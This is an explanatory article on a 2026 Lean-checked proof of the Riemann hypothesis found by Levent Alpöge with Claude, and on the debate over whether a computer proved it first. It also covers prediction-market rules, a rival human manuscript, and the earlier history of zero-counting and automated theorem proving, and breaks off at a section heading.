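# Would a computer prove the Riemann hypothesis before a human? The bet, its outcome and the record of automated theorem proving

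## The Riemann hypothesis and machine-checked proof

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers, in 1859. It became the best-known open problem in mathematics, and for decades people bet on whether a machine would settle it before a human did. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a program can check. A day later, the communities that build Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declares "full confidence" that it is correct.

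RH is true, but it does not follow that the machine won. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge without mentioning AI. Two days later, Euronews published *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), whose headline credits only AI. Either description is defensible. A man chose the problem and steered the work, a model supplied much of the argument, and other programs checked it. Whether a computer proved it first depends on which of these activities counts as proving.

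### The statement

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ(s). For any number s greater than 1 it is an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum comes to about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that the same function is also a product, with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/7ˢ) × …

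To see why, we can write the factor for 2 as 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …, do the same for every other prime, and multiply everything out. The term 1/12ˢ comes from multiplying 1/4ˢ from the factor for 2, 1/3ˢ from the factor for 3, and 1 from each of the others. Every whole number splits into primes in exactly one way, so every term of the sum appears exactly once. The sum over all the whole numbers therefore contains information about the primes.

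Riemann let s be a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Such a number corresponds to a point on a plane, with the real part a measured across and the imaginary part b measured upward. The sum settles to a definite value only where the real part of s is above 1. However, the function has exactly one continuation to the rest of the plane that is smooth in the strict sense of complex analysis, and it is defined everywhere except at s = 1, where it goes to infinity. The first step in finding it is to alternate the signs of the sum. The resulting series, 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …, converges wherever the real part of s is positive and equals ζ(s) multiplied by 1 − 2/2ˢ, so dividing by that factor gives ζ(s) in this larger region. The factor is zero at s = 1 and at infinitely many other points, spaced evenly above and below it on the line with real part 1, where one takes a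 limit instead. For the remaining half of the plane, an equation of Riemann's relates the value at s to the value at 1 − s.

A zero of the function is an s at which ζ(s) = 0. The same equation produces zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call trivial. All the others are nontrivial, and their real parts lie between 0 and 1. The lowest one above the horizontal axis is near 1/2 + 14.13i. Nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the critical line, the vertical line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. RH is the statement that every nontrivial zero lies on this line.

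The generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) makes the same claim for a family of functions. One of them is given by the series 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which skips the even numbers and has a plus sign for numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 and a minus sign for those that leave remainder 3. Its zeros govern how evenly the primes divide between the two remainders. A Dirichlet character χ is a function on the whole numbers that repeats with some period q, satisfies χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n), and is zero exactly at the numbers sharing a factor with q. Its Dirichlet L-function is the sum of χ(n)/nˢ over all n, continued to the plane as before. If χ is always 1, the L-function is the zeta function. According to GRH, every zero of every Dirichlet L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. The 2026 release covers both hypotheses.

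### What the hypothesis controls

Near a large number t, roughly one number in log t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Around a million, that is about one in fourteen. Integrating 1/log t from 0 to x gives the logarithmic integral, li(x), which estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which states that the ratio of π(x) to li(x) tends to 1 as x grows. The theorem still allows large errors in the estimate, and RH concerns the size of those errors.

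There are 78,498 primes below a million. The logarithmic integral gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if RH holds, then for every x from 2,657 upward the gap is smaller than

√x × log x / 8π

where π is now the usual 3.14159. For x = 1,000,000 the square root is 1,000, the logarithm is about 13.8 and 8π is about 25.1, so the permitted error is about 550. The actual gap uses less than a quarter of that. For x equal to a trillion the bound is about 1.1 million, against some 37.6 billion primes. The implication also runs backward: as *Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis* (2024) records, Schoenfeld's inequality for all x from 2,657 on is equivalent to RH. One could therefore state the hypothesis to somebody who had never met a complex number.

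A formula of Riemann's links the zeros to the errors by expressing the count of primes as li(x) plus corrections, mainly one oscillating term for each nontrivial zero. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows roughly like x^β, and the zero's imaginary part sets how fast the wave oscillates. If every β is 1/2, the total error stays within roughly the square root of x, up to logarithmic factors. A zero off the critical line would have a mirror image on the other side, so one of the pair would have β above 1/2. The error would then exceed some fixed multiple of x^β / log x for arbitrarily large x.

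The example of a million does not need RH. Johnston (2021), in *Improving bounds on prime counting functions by partial verification*, proved Schoenfeld's inequality without assuming RH for every x between 2,657 and about 1.1 × 10²⁶, using a computer check of all the zeros with imaginary part up to three trillion. In *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, an essay written in 2026 before the proof appeared, the mathematician Lloyd Trefethen concluded that any zero off the line would have to be so high up that no present computer could detect its effect on the primes. He expected the value of a proof to lie in its methods, above all in the chance that they would extend to GRH, from which many other results follow. Trefethen quotes the number theorist Peter Sarnak, who told a Harvard audience that April, "It's an interesting problem when you add “G” to “RH”." By that standard, a proof of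 RH alone would have been less important than the one Alpöge released.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, skip steps that a trained reader can supply, and rely on colleagues to notice mistakes. A formal proof is written in a fixed logical language and includes every step, each following from earlier ones by a stated rule, so that a program can check the whole proof. People and AI models write formal proofs in software called proof assistants, and rewriting ordinary mathematics in this form is called formalization. Proof assistants include Coq, Isabelle, Mizar and Lean. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and it has become the most widely used, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

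Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers a and b, and states after the colon what is to be proved. The second line proves it by applying `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem already in Lean's library, to a and b. In Lean every object has a type (the number 7 has the type `Nat`), a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean therefore checks the proof by working out the type of the second line and comparing it with the statement in the first. If someone replaced `Nat.add_comm` with `Nat.mul_comm`, the corresponding fact about multiplication, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

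The main theorem of the 2026 release has the same shape and fits on one line: `theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := rhOfAll`. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, the computer scientist Eryk Schiller (2026) compiled the entire archive and traced `rhOfAll` to a proof spread over 175,187 files. Four further theorems in the release concern the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted another proof of the same five statements, in about 76,000 lines.

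Lean's kernel makes the final comparison of types. Everything around it, such as the editor and the routines that search for missing steps, exists to make proofs easier to write, and may contain errors. Lean translates whatever those tools produce into a much simpler language and passes it to the kernel. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who write proof checkers, explains that to believe a proof, one can ignore possible bugs in the search and trust only a small program applied to its result. Because the kernel can also have bugs, Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) advises exporting a proof and running it through several independently written checkers, as people did with the proof of RH.

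A kernel can only establish that a conclusion follows from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and a careless or dishonest author can add new ones. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the official manual, has a two-line example in which the first line declares a falsehood to be true, the second uses it to prove that 2 = 5, and both compile. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For RH, Schiller found only the three standard ones that mathematicians use throughout Lean's library. Under these axioms, statements that imply each other are equal, one may pick an element from any nonempty collection, and objects that one has decided to identify become equal.

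A Lean proof of RH would rest on slightly stronger logical assumptions than usual, but logicians have studied them for a long time and few mathematicians would worry about them. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is free of contradiction if and only if the same is true of ordinary set theory extended by infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) later proved, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in that extended set theory. This result applies to RH, which can be put in this form, as Schoenfeld's inequality suggests.

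The statement is the weaker point. A kernel cannot detect when a definition fails to express what its author meant, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says explicitly that Lean cannot establish this. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement, though it will never compile a proof of it.

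For RH this danger was small because Mathlib, the library of definitions and proved theorems that Lean's community has built and reviewed, contained a definition of RH before anyone had a proof. Mathlib has more than a million lines, according to Lean's website. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of these functions and a formal statement of the hypothesis. The definition says that for every complex s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even integer, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition about 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ(1) a placeholder. A number theorist can read this definition in a minute. Other famous problems are much harder to state in Lean. Xena reports that in November 2026 the statement of the Hodge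 conjecture, a problem in geometry, took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

### Calculating, finding and checking

The phrase "computer proof" can refer to three different jobs, and the outcome of the bet on the Riemann hypothesis depends on which one is meant.

Computers have calculated 12,363,153,437,138 zeros of the zeta function, and all of them lie on the critical line. If any of these had been off the line, the computer would have disproved RH by arithmetic alone. Calculation can't prove RH, because it checks particular cases and there are infinitely many zeros. It can still yield theorems about a limited range, such as Johnston's, but a person first had to prove that the zeros up to a certain height constrain the primes up to a certain size.

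Finding a proof means working out the argument, including which objects to construct, which intermediate facts to aim for, and in what order. When a machine does this, it is called automated theorem proving. Finding is by far the hardest of the three to reduce to routine, because there is no list of cases to work through and a promising approach can fail after hundreds of pages. Alpöge and Claude found the proof of RH together.

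Machine checking starts with an existing argument. For example, two men proved the prime number theorem in 1896, and according to the Simons Foundation, young mathematicians at a 2025 workshop in New York finished formalizing a proof in Lean, working eight hours a day for five days on the remaining steps. Lean checked the result, but that does not mean a computer proved the theorem in 2025.

A kernel gives the same result for the same proof whether a professor or a language model typed it. The certificate of 21 November therefore establishes that RH is true, but not who found the proof. Anyone trying to collect on the bet needs evidence of who had which idea and when, and needs to have agreed beforehand on how much human help a machine may receive.

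## What it means for a computer to prove a theorem first

The bet that a computer would prove RH before a human takes the form of prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and published predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that RH was the one mathematical result people had named in advance, over three decades, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Such a prediction can stay vague, but a market needs rules for deciding whom to pay, so a market on this question must define "computer", "prove", "first" and "human".

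Prediction markets have had trouble with much easier words. In early 2026, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi, two large markets, argued about whether Cardi B's dancing onstage at the Super Bowl was a "performance". According to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), Polymarket decided that it was, while Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds.

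### How the markets drew the lines

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write. One of these, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, had four outcomes. Pure human effort meant that mathematicians produced the proof "without significant AI assistance". The AI outcome required a system to generate the proof "(mostly) independently", with humans verifying it afterward. Human-AI collaboration required substantial contributions from both, and the fourth outcome was no proof.

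The November 2026 proof fits the collaboration outcome best. A simple bet on human against machine has no such outcome, so the bettors would have to credit shared work to one side. The three-way version is still open to dispute because its author never said how much help is "significant" or how independent is "mostly".

Another question, Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, had a far looser rule. Any AI model, public or private, only had to write out a correct proof by the end of 2025, even if a human had found it first. One trader asked whether it would count if he trained a model on a published proof and had it reproduce the paper word for word, and the question's creator said yes. Another trader objected that for a model with internet access, the question was then just whether anyone would prove the hypothesis.

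A third market was Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* Under its rules, the first proof is the one released publicly first, and the deadline can move if a proof is public but experts have not yet settled whether it is valid. A proof counts if OpenAI's researchers "produced (or co-produced)" it with the company's resources, so a proof with human co-authors would qualify. The market would also have paid out for a proof that RH is false, or that it is undecidable, meaning that the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute it. A proof of undecidability would show that RH is true, because if RH were false, a long enough calculation would refute it by finding a zero off the critical line.

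*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about the seven problems, RH among them, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. A related but much stricter question on the site is about when an AI system "operating independently" will settle one of these problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. A proof that Alpöge had to guide does not obviously qualify, even if a journal publishes it.

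The markets also differ on what counts as proving. The three-way Manifold market requires peer review, publication in a prestigious journal and recognition by leading experts. A market listed in Coinrithm's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses the date someone posts the proof, but a majority must accept it. The Clay Institute was the judge for the market on writing out a proof. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute holds that a formal check alone does not meet its rules and that mathematicians must also understand the proof, so the market would still be unresolved if its deadline had been later.

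Such conditions exist because people have announced proofs of RH many times. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, a winner of both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented a five-page proof that relied on a constant from physics. Popular Science's *A British mathematician thinks he’s cracked a secret worth a million bucks* reported that other mathematicians were wary of it, and the proof did not hold up. A market that paid on announcement would have paid out then. But with a journal requirement, the three-way market may be void even if Lean has checked a proof, because no journal has published one by the 2028 deadline.

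Bylines mostly reflect policy, so they don't settle whether a proof counts as "human". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI signs its recent mathematical results with the company's name, that Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and that Google DeepMind's researchers sign their own names. If the bet followed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, no computer could win, because the declaration holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems.

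Private prizes run into the same difficulty. The set theorist Asaf Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky for solving a problem about the axiom of choice. When OpenAI announced a solution in October 2026, at least two people asked whether he would send the bottle to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Karagila (2026) answered no in *Blog posts from 2026*.

### Three ways for a machine to win

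David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined several things, including having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it and being embarrassed by a mistake. The bet is mainly about having the idea. On one reading, a machine wins if it supplies the decisive ideas, whoever directed the work. Mathematicians already assign credit roughly this way, since a supervisor who suggests a problem does not get credit for the theorem. Under this reading, a machine could win even if it needed months of prompting, but not if it copied out a human's proof.

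It is hard to tell which ideas in a long proof were decisive, and experts may not agree until they understand it. For RH, Alpöge and Claude both have a claim to the decisive ideas. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting, by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Much of the mathematics came from earlier work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

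That borrowing should not count against Claude. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane, the mathematician Tim Gowers noted that the model had used difficult mathematics by humans, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution. Mathematicians also build on earlier work, and nobody concludes that their predecessors proved their theorems.

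A stricter reading is that the machine must work without expert guidance. Somebody always has to choose the problem and start the program, so a usable rule would have to list what else a person may do. Anyone can tell a model to keep going or report that Lean has rejected a step, but it takes an expert to recognize that a half-finished argument resembles one that worked elsewhere and deserves another week of work. A fair test would be to give somebody who knows no number theory the same model and computing time.

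The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that the solution required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's guidance is good evidence that Claude did not win in this stricter sense. It is weaker evidence that Claude could not have, because a guided attempt does not show what an unguided one would have produced. AI models have solved other open problems with little help. According to Torres, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

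One could also say that a machine wins if no human could have found the proof at that time without it. People had failed for 167 years, which suggests that the problem was beyond them, but not that it would have stayed so for another year or two. Even if Claude was indispensable, that would not mean Claude proved the theorem. Galileo could not have discovered Jupiter's moons without a telescope, but the discovery is credited to him. This reading measures how far machines have extended what people can do. That may be what matters most to someone who, like Yudkowsky, treats RH as a warning sign, but it is a poor guide to who proved the theorem.

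Specialists are unsure how to describe what happened. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf. He later agreed with a commenter that the comparison gave Alpöge too little agency, and added, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement."

### Masullo's manuscript

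Whether a human could have proved RH in 2026 without AI became a practical question on the day of the release. At 10:18 a.m. Pacific time, a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo. The draft, *The Music of the Primes*, proposes a proof of GRH. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist and Masullo's former adviser, had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good".

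Masullo had begun the work twelve years earlier. He and Conrad knew that gaps remained and had planned to spend about another year on it, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report. The draft is also meant to prove a version of GRH that covers more functions than the Dirichlet L-functions in Alpöge's release.

APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese article on the two proofs, outlines Masullo's method. It starts from André Weil's formula, which equates a sum over the primes with a sum over all the nontrivial zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes recast this as a trace formula. A trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of a square table of numbers, or the equivalent for an infinite table. Connes's version worked only for finitely many primes at a time, and Masullo set out to extend it to all of them. He splits the infinite table into pieces, prime by prime, and argues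 that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing, which would reduce the problem to the case Connes had handled.

The last step is unusual. Masullo measures the size of functions so coarsely that his formula includes only the zeros in a narrow vertical strip around the critical line, while Weil's includes every zero. If both formulas hold and have the same sum over the primes, the zeros outside the strip must contribute nothing, so there are none. Since the strip can be made arbitrarily narrow, every zero lies on the line.

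The draft does not contain all of this argument. On page 514, the section that should fit the pieces together consists of a heading and a footnote, "Include section." The chapter that should derive GRH is two pages long, and one of its theorems consists, in effect, only of "Let F be a number field". A later chapter relies on a theorem that Masullo never states. APPSO counted 17 references that appear only as "??".

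The first six chapters, more than 300 pages, are largely complete, and the trace formula for individual primes may be a real contribution. But a reader on the forum LessWrong, who went through the draft with AI tools, said the missing step is nearly equivalent to GRH. If so, most of the difficulty is still in the part Masullo has not written.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models", as Torres quotes him. According to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026), he wrote that every doubt would have to be resolved to the mathematical community's satisfaction. Calegari gives little weight to the AI reports because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. His caution is reasonable for subtle mistakes,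 but a missing section is obvious without an AI model. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) repeats Conrad's remark to Scientific American that the manuscript is "undergoing major revision".

Suppose that the draft had been complete and correct. The winner would then have depended on which date counts:

| What fixes the date | Alpöge and Claude | Masullo | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the whole argument | 16 November 2026 | Months earlier | Masullo |
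| Making it public | 20 November | 20 November, a few hours later | Alpöge and Claude |
| Passing a formal check | 21 November | Not yet | Alpöge and Claude |
| Publication in a journal | Not yet | Not yet | Undecided |

Under the OpenAI market's release-date rule, anyone who had backed the humans would have lost by a few hours, although a human had found a proof months before. The rule is easy to apply, but it penalizes people for checking their work. Conrad complained of this choice between disclosing an unfinished paper and watching an AI company take the credit. Going by the date of discovery would be fairer to Masullo, but it would encourage people to produce old drafts, and a market would need a witness such as Conrad to date them.

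If journal publication had been required, referees might well have finished reviewing the 940 pages of prose before anyone turned the 17 million lines of Lean into a paper. Traders in the three-way Manifold market could then have argued that pure human effort was the first to meet every condition, long after the Lean proof was public.

If Masullo's draft were repaired, someone would have to decide which date counts. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, and Wiles closed it in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help. Nobody else had published a proof in between, so the choice of date did not matter. It would matter for Masullo. A draft without its central step is not yet a valid proof, so any sensible rule would use the date of the repair, and he would come second on RH.

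It is also unclear whether a repaired proof would still be purely human. AI models have already helped readers find faults in the original, and a trader could argue that this is "significant AI assistance". Masullo would also know from Claude and Alpöge's work that GRH is true for Dirichlet L-functions. None of this would make the mathematics less valuable. Calegari, who rejects the idea of a race, writes that Masullo would deserve praise if he finished a completely different argument on his own. Masullo could still be the first to prove the wider version of GRH, since Alpöge has so far said only that he expects his own method to extend beyond Dirichlet L-functions.

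## Calculation and proof search before language models

Before language models, computers could contribute to a proof mainly by calculation, as when they checked trillions of zeros of the zeta function, or by search, combining axioms by fixed rules until the desired theorem appeared. Neither method came close to proving RH. But in 1996 a search program settled a problem that people had failed to solve for about sixty years, so the question of whether a computer can prove a theorem before a human predates the dispute over Claude and Alpöge.

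### Counting zeros

Riemann calculated the first few zeros by hand. By 1936 Edward Titchmarsh had reached 1,041, all on the critical line, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alan Turing doubted the hypothesis and hoped a machine would find a counterexample. He began building one out of gears in 1939, but the war interrupted him. In June 1950 he tried again on the Manchester Mark 1, an early electronic computer whose vacuum tubes burned out almost daily. Booker's *Turing and the Primes* quotes Turing's remark that the work might never have happened if the machine had not kept running from three one afternoon until eight the next morning. In that time it covered the roughly 1,050 zeros with imaginary parts between about 24,900 and 25,700 and found no counterexample.

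A computer works with a limited number of decimals, so it can't distinguish a real part of exactly 1/2 from one that differs in the hundredth decimal place. Titchmarsh and Turing got around this with a function Z(t), which is real for every real t and has the same absolute value as ζ(1/2 + it). It is therefore zero exactly where the zeta function has a zero on the critical line. If Z(t) is positive at one point and negative a little further on, its graph must cross the axis in between, so a program can establish that there is a zero exactly on the line without calculating its precise position.

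Sign changes prove that there are zeros on the line, but not that there are none elsewhere. For that one needs N(T), the number of all nontrivial zeros with imaginary part between 0 and T, whatever their real parts. It is close to

M(T) = (T/2π) × log(T/2πe) + 7/8

where e is about 2.718. At T = 100 the formula gives 29.002, and Z(t) changes sign 29 times before 100, so every zero up to that height seems to be on the line. The trouble is that M(T) is only an approximation. Nobody has seen it miss by more than 4, but zeros off the line come in pairs, so an error of 2 is enough to hide one.

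Before Turing, people worked out N(T) by separate calculations that might fail at greater heights. Turing found a check that the machine could do by itself, using a whole range of T. John Littlewood had shown that N(T) − M(T) averages close to 0 over a long range, and Turing derived explicit limits on that average. If the number of sign changes minus M(T) also averages about 0, the program has missed no zeros. It can only miss them in even numbers, either because they are off the line or because it stepped over two crossings very close together. If it had missed any, the true N(T) would be at least 2 higher than the count throughout the range, and N(T) − M(T) would average about 2 or more, which Turing's limits rule out.

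All later checks use a version of this method. Derrick Lehmer reached 25,000 zeros in 1956, three mathematicians reached 1.5 billion in 1986, and Xavier Gourdon and Patrick Demichel reached ten trillion in 2004. *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12* (Platt and Trudgian, 2020) reports the current record of twelve trillion zeros. It goes only 22 percent higher than Gourdon's check, and its main purpose was rigor. Gourdon had not published in a peer-reviewed journal, and it was unclear how his program kept rounding errors from accumulating. Such errors matter because the sign of Z(t) is unknown when its computed value is smaller than the possible error.

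Platt and Trudgian used interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it and carries the intervals through every operation. They counted a sign only if the whole interval was entirely positive or entirely negative. The computation took 7.5 million core hours. Gourdon's program had covered the critical line about 725 times as fast, partly because it sampled about one point per zero, compared with 25 for theirs. A version checked in Lean has only reached height 10⁸ so far.

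In all this work, people supplied the formula for Z(t), the limits on the average and the error analysis, and the machine did the arithmetic. Turing thought the machine's lack of initiative was an advantage. He wrote that people who calculate by hand have their own ideas about how to do certain steps, but that a machine is free of "this kind of indiscipline".

### True for every number tested

Twelve trillion confirmed zeros are some evidence for RH, but a statement in number theory can hold as far as anyone has tested and still be false. One example is the claim that the logarithmic integral li(x) always exceeds π(x), the number of primes up to x. Littlewood disproved it in 1914 by showing that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely many times. Yet li(x) is larger at a million, as in the earlier example, and at 10²⁴ it is larger by about 17 billion. Carl Friedrich Gauss checked the claim up to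 three million, and later computations extended this to 10¹⁹ (Revers, 2025, *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)*).

Riemann's formula shows why tests miss this. Besides the wave from each zero, it has a steady negative term of about √x / log x, which is why li(x) usually overestimates π(x). For π(x) to exceed li(x), many waves must be near their crests at once, which is rare because their frequencies differ. Littlewood proved that the waves do sometimes outweigh the steady term, but the ratio that his theorem guarantees grows only like log log log x, which is about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶.

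The lowest known crossover is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, farther than anyone can count primes. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found it by adding up the waves from a million computed zeros, so calculating zeros helped refute a claim that direct counting had supported. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* shows that π(x) is larger than li(x) for at least 10¹⁵⁴ consecutive whole numbers around that point. An earlier crossover may exist, since there are weaker candidates as low as 10¹⁷⁶.

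The Mertens conjecture is more closely related to RH, because a proof of it would also have proved RH. It assigns a whole number the value 1 if the number is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if it is divisible by the square of a prime. The number 1, which has no prime factors, gets the value 1. M(x), which is unrelated to the M(T) above, is the sum of these values up to x. For x = 10 the nonzero values are 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the sum is −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens tabulated M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured that its absolute value is below √x for every x greater than 1.

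Computers have found no exception to the Mertens conjecture. Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, calculated every value of M(x) for x up to 10¹⁶ and, separately, M(10²⁵), which is −258,560,632,948, or about 8 percent of the size the conjecture allows. Robert von Sterneck had proposed a stricter limit of half √x for all x above 200. That limit holds up to a billion, but a computer search in 1963 found that it fails near 7.76 billion.

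Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985 without finding an x at which it fails. Kim and Nguyen explain the method in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025). If the conjecture were true, M(x)/√x would be a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros. Odlyzko and te Riele used an algorithm for finding short vectors in a grid to look for a place where many crests nearly coincide, and there the sum exceeds 1. Kim and Nguyen also show that the smallest counterexample is below e to the power 1.96 × 10¹⁹, a number with more than eight quintillion digits. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) describes attempts to locate it exactly as futile for now. The disproof doesn't count against RH, which only requires M(x) to grow more slowly than any power of x with an exponent above 1/2.

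A finite calculation can complete a proof if a theorem covers everything beyond it. Harald Helfgott describes an example in *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018). In 2013 he proved that every odd number from 7 on is a sum of three primes. His analysis handled numbers from 10²⁷ up, which left too many to test one by one. But others had already checked by computer that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is a sum of two primes. Helfgott and Platt therefore made a list of primes extending past 10²⁷, with gaps small enough that subtracting some listed prime from any remaining odd number gives an even number in the checked range. For RH, nobody had a theorem covering all zeros above some height, so no amount of checking could finish the proof.

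### Four colors

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map on a plane so that neighboring regions differ. There are infinitely many maps, but in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite one. If some maps needed a fifth color, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken proved, largely by hand, that this map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. For each arrangement, a computer then checked that one could replace it with something smaller, color the smaller map with four colors, and turn the result into a four-coloring of the original. The smallest map needing a fifth color would therefore need only four, which is a contradiction, so no such map exists.

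The proof took 256 pages plus the computation. Many mathematicians doubted whether they should accept a proof that no person could check in full, and readers also found flaws. A corrected version was not complete until 1995, according to Math Scholar's *Are humans or computers better at mathematics?* In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in Coq that covered both the reasoning and the case checks, so nobody has to trust the old programs. In the original proof, Appel and Haken devised the strategy and most of the list, and the machine did the long check they had specified.

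### Refutation by resolution

A search program has to find the argument itself. Robinson's 1965 paper *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* reduced logical deduction to a single rule suited to computers. A program using this rule assumes that the claim is false and looks for a contradiction. It writes the axioms and this assumption as clauses, which are statements joined by "or". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the program removes both and joins what is left into a new clause. From "p or q" and "not p or r" it gets "q or r", which follows because q holds if p is false and r holds if p is true.

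For example, take the facts that 12 is a multiple of 4 and that multiples of 4 are even. To prove that 12 is even, the program starts with three clauses:

1. 12 is a multiple of 4.
2. 12 is not a multiple of 4, or 12 is even.
3. 12 is not even.

The third clause is the negation of the claim. Combining clauses 1 and 2 gives "12 is even", and combining that with clause 3 leaves an empty clause, which cannot be true. The three clauses therefore contradict each other, so if the first two are true, 12 is even.

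In practice the second clause would be about any number n, and the program would have to find the value 12 itself. Earlier programs tried substitutions in bulk, and Robinson complained of the "enormous rate of growth" of the resulting sets. He imagined an all-knowing demon that would supply the right substitutions, as the mathematician using the program had been doing. Resolution makes only the substitutions that let two clauses match. Robinson also proved that it is complete, meaning that if a set of clauses is contradictory, some sequence of resolution steps leads to the empty clause.

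A complete search method can still take many steps to find a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* works through a problem with four starting clauses. A program that combines every possible pair writes 21 lines before it reaches the contradiction, and derives the same clause six times. If it always uses its latest result in the next step, it needs only eight lines. On research problems, derivations can run to hundreds of thousands of steps, and the choice of strategy matters far more.

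### The Robbins conjecture

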